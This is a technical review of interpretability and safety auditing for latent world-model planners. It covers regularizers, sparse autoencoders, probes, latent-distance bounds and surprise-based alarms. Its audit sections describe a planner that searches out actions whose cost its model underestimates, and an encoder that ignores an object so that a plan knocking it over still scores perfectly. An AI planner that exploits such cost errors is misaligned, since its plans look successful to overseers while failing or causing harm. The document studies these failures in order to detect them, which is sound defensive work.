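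Adding a ridge probe's weights to the activations worked well for the arm, moving its reading by 60 to 340 pixels. Copying some activations from another frame also worked when the block had the same angle in both frames. In the best case, the arm's reading moved 5.5 times as much as the other readings.

Editing sparse autoencoder entries failed for every factor. In a 768-entry dictionary, three of the five entries most useful for predicting the block's vertical position mainly tracked something else, and larger dictionaries didn't help.

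No method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much. orikabeli's explanation is that in the training data the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to separate the two, and no later edit can separate them.

That explanation is plausible but probably too strong. The encoder sees one frame at a time, and the arm can take many positions while the block stays put. The small networks also recovered both positions accurately (R² of at least 0.984), so the latent does distinguish them. If linear probes with weights w_arm and w_block can read the two positions, then a step along

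w_block − (w_block·w_arm / ‖w_arm‖²) w_arm

changes the block's reading and leaves the arm's alone. The post doesn't describe trying this. If it failed on the non-linear readouts, the edited latent might no longer resemble that of any real frame. orikabeli proposes a more direct test, which is to retrain the encoder on frames that place the arm and the block independently.

The ridge direction worked better than the difference between the average activations for frames with the arm on one side and frames with it on the other. This matters for the regularizer because the two directions would be the same in an isotropic Gaussian latent that encodes the arm linearly. The edited activations therefore probably weren't isotropic Gaussian.

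The block's horizontal position was readable from the encoder's first layer (R² of 0.73), but edits became selective only in the last few layers. Huang and Chang found a similar gap in their counting network, where a summary vector contained the count by the middle layers but affected the output only in the final ones.

Neither editing experiment tested whether the model's predictions changed. Joseph and colleagues measured the decoded direction, and orikabeli left LeWorldModel's predictor out of the edits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a more complete test on a driving planner. The test changes the camera image while holding all other inputs fixed, records which sparse features respond, then changes those features directly and measures how the planner behaves.

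### Could a Gaussian latent be harder for a sparse dictionary?

orikabeli suspects that SIGReg works against separating objects, because it spreads variance evenly without giving each object its own directions. There is a mathematical reason to think it could also hamper sparse autoencoders, but this is a hypothesis that nobody appears to have tested on trained encoders.

A sparse autoencoder can find a direction if most inputs contain almost none of it and a few contain a lot. For example, two independent factors might each be zero 90% of the time and otherwise Gaussian, scaled to an overall variance of 1. The average absolute value of a coordinate is 0.25 along the true axes and 0.35 after a 45-degree rotation, so a penalty on absolute values is lower along the true axes. If both factors are Gaussian on every input, the average is 0.80 at every angle, and the directions that the autoencoder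 learns depend on where its training started.

Zheng and colleagues observed this failure in two simpler methods, FastICA and Varimax, which search the latent for non-Gaussian or sparse directions. On encoders trained in simulated worlds with Gaussian factors, both methods left the factors nearly as mixed as before. DSReg, which also uses the observations, separated them. Edits and controllers that act through only a few coordinates then worked better, while linear probes on the full latent scored the same. This supports the idea that mixing makes a latent harder to edit, but the experiment compares rotations of one latent, so it doesn't show how regularizers differ.

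Equal variances are probably not the problem. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of two language models before fitting sparse autoencoders. The accuracy of probes that use a single dictionary entry rose from about 0.76 to 0.81. A score for removing misleading cues by switching off entries rose from 0.18 to 0.27 for autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty, but didn't change significantly for TopK autoencoders. Reconstruction got slightly worse.

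Whitening preserves sparse directions because it changes variances and correlations but doesn't make the data Gaussian. If the embeddings exactly matched SIGReg's target, an isotropic Gaussian, the autoencoder would have no sparse directions to find. But trained networks miss that target, so some sparse directions may survive.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have fitted the same sparse autoencoder to encoders that differ only in their regularizer. The closest studies compare whole models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) scores each feature by the consistency of the images that activate it. Across settings, scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for a specialised medical model, and from 0.038 to 0.202 for a network with random weights. The two trained models differ in much more than how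 they avoid collapse.

Scores of this kind could also bias a comparison of regularizers, because they depend on a network to measure how similar the images are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score is inflated when this network is more anisotropic, meaning that its embeddings are concentrated in some directions. Regularizers control this property, so scoring each encoder's features with its own embeddings would give the most anisotropic encoder an unfair advantage. A comparison should therefore use the same outside network to score every encoder's features.

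A controlled experiment could work as follows:

1. Train the same world model on the same recordings with VICReg, SIGReg and a rectified target, plus a stop-gradient version as a baseline, using several seeds for each. A simulator supplies the true factors. For photographs, Kuang and colleagues have already trained encoders with VICReg, a non-negative version of VICReg, SimCLR and rectified targets.
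2. Fit ordinary probes first, and compare only models from which they recover the same factors. Otherwise a dictionary could score badly just because the encoder had lost the block.
3. Fit the same sparse autoencoder to every latent, several times, both before and after whitening. If whitening removes a difference between regularizers, uneven variances or correlations were the likely cause. An untrained encoder provides a floor.
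4. Measure how well dictionaries from different starts agree, and how well single entries predict single factors, including for arrangements of the arm and the block withheld from fitting. Test people's descriptions of the entries on new frames, mixed with random ones.
5. Change one entry at a time, and check whether the predicted latents and the planner's actions change as the description implies.

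If the hypothesis about Gaussian latents is right, sparse autoencoders trained from different random initializations should learn less similar dictionaries on the SIGReg model than on the rectified model, even when probes on the full latents score the same. If the dictionaries are equally similar for both models, the symmetry of SIGReg's target probably matters little for sparse autoencoders in practice.

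## How should someone audit an agent that plans in such a feature space?

An auditor should list the factors that matter for safety and check each one separately: whether a probe can recover it from the latent, whether it affects latent distance, whether the predictor forecasts it correctly, and whether changing it changes the plan. Variance, effective dimension and other statistics of the whole latent can't replace these checks, because latents that encode different factors can have the same statistics.

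LeWorldModel's planner scores plans only by latent distance to the goal, and it produces no picture of the expected outcome for a person to inspect. If the encoder leaves out an object, that object doesn't affect the score, so a plan that knocks it over can still score perfectly.

An encoder can satisfy an anti-collapse regularizer and allow perfect prediction while ignoring an object that the task depends on. Suppose an agent and a block share a table, and each of their four coordinates has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The encoder outputs only the agent's two coordinates, divided by 10 cm. If these coordinates are independent, the latent is an exact isotropic Gaussian with a participation ratio of 2 out of 2, so it satisfies VICReg, whitening and SIGReg. If the agent's movement depends only on its actions, the prediction error can also be zero. But when the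 goal image shows the block in a new position, the planning cost reaches zero once the agent matches its own position in that image, even if the block hasn't moved. A larger latent can do the same if its extra dimensions encode non-linear functions of the agent's position.

### Probing each factor

The list of factors should come from the hazards of the task rather than the labels the simulator supplies. For a robot arm near people, it might include the position of a person's hand, whether the gripper is holding something, and how fast the arm is moving. Maes and colleagues found that a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent barely recovered the arm's joint velocities (a correlation of 0.095), but a single frame doesn't show motion directly. The predictor receives up to three successive latents, so a probe for speed should too.

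The auditor then fits probes on some episodes and tests them on others, at the layer the planner uses, with an untrained encoder as a control. It helps to convert R² into an error in physical units. If a block's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of 2.2 cm. If the standard deviation is 50 cm, the same R² means 11 cm. The largest errors also matter, because a probe with a low average error can still make a few dangerous ones.

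For objects that rarely move by themselves, an audit should score probes separately on frames where the object rests and frames where the agent moves it. In the example, suppose the agent pushes the block in 90% of recorded frames, the two positions have a correlation of 0.9 in those frames, and they are unrelated in the other 10%. A probe for the block's position would then get an R² of 0.66 over all frames, even though the latent contains only the agent's position. On the resting frames alone, the same probe would score −0.66. Predicting the block's position from the agent's true position is a useful control. Here it would also score 0.66 over all frames, which shows that the latent adds no information about the block beyond the agent's position.

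A failed probe doesn't prove that a factor is missing. In the PushT experiments by Ren and colleagues, linear probes for the block failed on new episodes in five of six SVReg runs, yet those models reached 75% of their goals on average. They may have encoded the block in a way that a linear probe fitted on 15 episodes could not recover. Non-linear probes and more episodes can help settle such cases.

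### When latent distance tracks progress

A factor that probes recover perfectly may still hardly affect the plan. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) proves that coordinates can encode the state exactly while contributing arbitrarily little to squared latent distance. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes the underlying mismatch, in which the planner relies on a distance that predictive training never explicitly tied to progress.

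Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, sets out conditions under which a small latent distance does imply physical closeness. Let y and y′ be two physical states and z and z′ their latents. For some μ above zero, a finite L and a slack δ, every pair of states must satisfy

μ‖y − y′‖ − δ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ L‖y − y′‖ + δ

The slack allows for irrelevant changes such as lighting. The left-hand inequality matters most for safety because it implies that if the latent distance to the goal is below a threshold τ, the physical distance is below (τ + δ)/μ. With μ = 0.5 per centimetre, δ = 1 and τ = 2, the state is within 6 cm of the goal. The right-hand inequality guarantees that states close enough to the goal fall below the threshold. With L = 2 per centimetre, this holds for any state within (τ − δ)/L = 0.5 cm.

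Lee calls avoiding collapse "necessary but not sufficient" for latent distance to track progress. A variance floor requires a batch of latents to spread out, but it still allows two different states to share a latent. In the example, two images show the agent in the same place and the block in positions 30 cm apart, yet their latent distance is zero. The left-hand inequality then requires δ/μ to be at least 30 cm, so the bound on physical distance exceeds 30 cm and is useless for the block. With any encoder, the same problem arises when the arm hides the block from the camera. It also arises with symmetrical objects, but that may be harmless if the task treats the identical-looking poses as equivalent.

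Lee's conditions suit a controller that checks whether it has reached a subgoal. A planner also has to rank candidate outcomes, which is harder. With L = 2, μ = 0.5 and no slack, the conditions guarantee a lower cost for the state nearer the goal only when the other state is more than four times as far away.

Lee proposes using a simulator to estimate the constants, by plotting latent distance against physical distance for many pairs of states and reading off the upper and lower edges of the plotted points. Lee's experiments did not do this. Random pairs would almost never have the agent in the same place and the block in a different one, so an auditor should construct pairs that differ in one factor at a time.

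The more common measure, rank correlation over random pairs, can fail to reveal that an encoder omits an object. If the agent and the block vary independently and count equally towards the true distance, the example encoder gets a rank correlation of 0.67 without encoding the block. On PushT, Ren and colleagues measured 0.67 for SVReg and 0.71 for Slow SVReg, although probes for the block mostly failed on SVReg and mostly worked on Slow SVReg. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that planning will fail either, since SIGReg had a correlation of only 0.29 on the cube task and still reached 87% of its goals.

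It is more informative to map the planning cost by fixing a goal, placing the agent at many positions and plotting the latent distance from each position to the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) did this for LeWorldModel and found a low-cost region around the goal, but also false low-cost regions far away that trapped the planner. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans did not compensate for the poor cost function. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) found that latent distance levels off as physical distance grows in both LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, so distant states look about equally far from the goal.

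Tests with nearby goals can hide this. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* that earlier TwoRoom tests placed goals at most 25 steps away, which made some of them almost trivial. In their own version, LeWorldModel reached 20% of goals 35 steps away and none at 75 steps or more. Their planner looked only ten steps ahead, and they tested ten starting positions per distance, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

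An auditor could also copy a comparison run on DINO-WM. It reached no goals at 155 steps, but it reached all of them when waypoints along the shortest path replaced the distant goal and the cost function rewarded passing close to each waypoint. Its features and predictor were therefore good enough for short stretches, and the distant goal was the problem. If waypoints don't help, the encoder or the predictor is a more likely cause.

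The remedy depends on whether the encoder still represents the block. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training a new head and predictor on a frozen stop-gradient encoder raised planning success on PushT from 49% to 87%. But a new head can't recover the block if the encoder has dropped it.

### Probing what the model predicts

The planner compares a predicted latent with an encoded goal, so the auditor has to probe both. LeWorldModel predicts five steps ahead, covering 25 actions, and in its tests the agent carried out all 25 before replanning. Errors can build up over those steps. When Maes and colleagues decoded predictions for the cube task, the predictions kept the scene's layout and the cube's movement but gradually lost the gripper's orientation.

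An auditor can run the same actions in the simulator and in the model, then apply the probe fitted on encoded latents to the final predicted latent. If the probe fails, the predictor has either lost the factor or represented it differently from the encoder. Both are problems because the distance between the predicted latent and the goal is meaningful only if they use the same code.

An auditor needs to test more than predictions for recorded actions, because the planner also has to compare actions that nobody recorded. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore tests whether actions change the task variables in the model as they do in the real environment. Neither good one-step prediction nor training on a task signal guarantees this. On one shared task, a self-supervised model preserved the effects of actions substantially better than a model trained with a task signal.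 An auditor can, for example, push a block left and right from the same state and compare the predicted difference in its position with the true one.

The hardest test is to check the model on actions the planner chooses. A planner searches for actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to find ones whose cost the model underestimates. On PushT, Ren and colleagues had to limit actions to the range in the recordings because the planner otherwise drove the agent out of the arena. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that searching for longer can replace a working plan with one that exploits the model's errors, on up to half of the problems the planner had already solved. These plans could not be identified using the model alone.

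That paper proposes a round-trip check, in which a small network estimates the total of the actions between two successive predicted states. If the plan moves the agent 8 units to the right but the predicted states imply only 3, the plan and the prediction are inconsistent. Adding this mismatch to the planning cost improved planning on three released world models and increased planning time by at most 3.1%. But the check only compares actions, so a prediction with the right agent movement and the wrong block position could still pass.

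Decoded images are weaker evidence. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained a decoder on LeWorldModel's latents and found that predicted latents decoded to plausible images even when control failed. An image can reveal that an object has vanished, but a plausible image doesn't show that the planner will use the object correctly. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which measures of the predictor and of false predictions during planning tracked success far better than probe accuracy did.

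### Changing the block and watching the plan

To test whether the planner uses a factor such as the block's position, the auditor can plan twice from the same starting image with the same random numbers, changing only the block's position in the goal image. The two target positions should require clearly different actions, such as pushes in opposite directions. The example encoder gives both goal images the same latent, so the two plans would be identical. The auditor can then run both plans in the simulator to check whether each moves the block towards its target, since a plan can change without improving.

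An auditor can test a single probe direction by editing the latent along it and comparing the effect with that of a random edit of the same length. The result is harder to interpret than the result of changing the image, because the edited latent may not correspond to any real scene. It can also be hard to change one variable alone. In the attempt on LeWorldModel described earlier, no edit changed the probe reading for the block without changing the one for the arm nearly as much. Changing the image avoids both problems when a simulator is available.

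### Surprise as an alarm

Probes need labels, which are rarely available once an agent is in use, but an auditor can measure the model's prediction error without them. Maes and colleagues used this error in a violation-of-expectation test, where surprise is the gap between what the model predicts and what it then observes. The idea comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible.

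One test compared three versions of each trajectory: one unchanged, one where an object suddenly changed colour, and one where one or more objects jumped to random positions. For LeWorldModel, the jumps raised surprise significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01, paired t-test), while the colour changes had a weaker effect that was not significant.

| Environment | What changed colour | What jumped | PLDM's surprise rose | DINO-WM's surprise rose |
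|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Agent | Agent | For both changes | For both changes |
| PushT | Block | Agent and block together | For both changes | For both changes |
| Cube | Cube | Cube | Weakly, not consistently significant | For neither change |

Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. The results point that way, but the two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. Maes and colleagues also don't report detection or false-alarm rates, which an auditor would need to set a threshold. Low sensitivity to colour would be a defect where colour matters, as with a warning light.

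Surprise can't reveal what the encoder ignores, and this is its main weakness. In the example, moving the block changes neither the predicted latent nor the observed one, so surprise stays at zero. The PushT test would not expose this because the agent jumped at the same time as the block, and the agent's jump alone could have caused the spike. The cube test is better evidence that the model tracks an object, since only the cube jumped. An auditor should move each listed factor alone and look closer at any that produce no surprise.

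Alarms for unfamiliar inputs also miss what the latent leaves out. *ATLAS* (2026) measures how far each latent lies from its nearest neighbours among 1,500 training frames, and tests whether this distance predicts failure over 200 planning episodes. It then computes the same distance using the simulator's true state. If the true-state distance predicts failures and the latent distance doesn't, the latent is missing something that those failures involved. *MEND* (2026) computes confidence from predicted latents without labels, which could help catch accumulating errors but probably not an object that was never in the latent.

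### Other runs and unfamiliar places

Testing several training runs shows how reliable a training method is, but each deployed model still needs its own audit. Slow SVReg lost the PushT block in one run out of six. If that is the true failure rate, an auditor who tested only three new runs would see no failures 58% of the time.

The test data should include states that the deployed planner visits. Recordings of a skilled agent contain few mistakes and, as discussed earlier, violate the assumptions under which theory predicts that linear probes will work. Ren and colleagues excluded one area of the city from all their training walks. With SIGReg, the probe's position error rose from 2.1 metres on new walks along familiar streets to 11.9 metres in the unseen area. With Slow SVReg, it rose from 1.6 to 6.3 metres. Testing only on new walks along familiar streets would have missed these increases.

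### What the regularizer changes for the auditor

The choice of regularizer affects which tools are likely to work, provided the trained features come close to their target:

| Training method | Easier for the auditor | Harder for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Linear probes, since few directions should be very weak | Single coordinates have no fixed meaning; the distribution can have almost any shape |
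| SIGReg | Linear probes; a known distribution to compare with | Single coordinates have no fixed meaning; principal components are a poor summary |
| SVReg | Leading principal components can form a map | The map may show only the agent |
| Rectified target | The set of active coordinates can be monitored over time | The meaning of a change in that set has to be established separately |
| Stop-gradient | Slow objects often remain readable | Jagged paths make distances hard to interpret; there is no target to check |

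With SIGReg or VICReg, an auditor shouldn't discard low-variance principal components before probing. Ren and colleagues found that both methods kept the cube's height only in those components, so an auditor who plotted just the leading ones would think the model had lost it. With SVReg on PushT, the leading components showed the agent, but an auditor couldn't tell from them that the block was hard to recover.

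Embedding length, which signalled ambiguous photographs in some image encoders, might serve as a further alarm if the same pattern holds in world models.

### From simulators to robots

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on one simulated task at a time. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, and its test scenes contain one or two objects in front of a fixed camera. The simulator supplies the true state, which makes probes, matched pairs and cost maps easy to produce. With a real robot, the auditor would need markers or motion capture to measure positions independently, and could not safely stage every hazard.

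The auditor has to repeat the checks after any change of camera, robot or task, because each can change which factors the encoder receives and keeps. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that latent models can overfit to the task and the robot body they were trained on. Changing the camera may matter as much as changing the regularizer. Lee's controller completed 10.5% of its simulated household tasks with one camera and 40.0% after Lee added a second camera on the wrist and retrained the controller. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Lee did not test why the second view helped.
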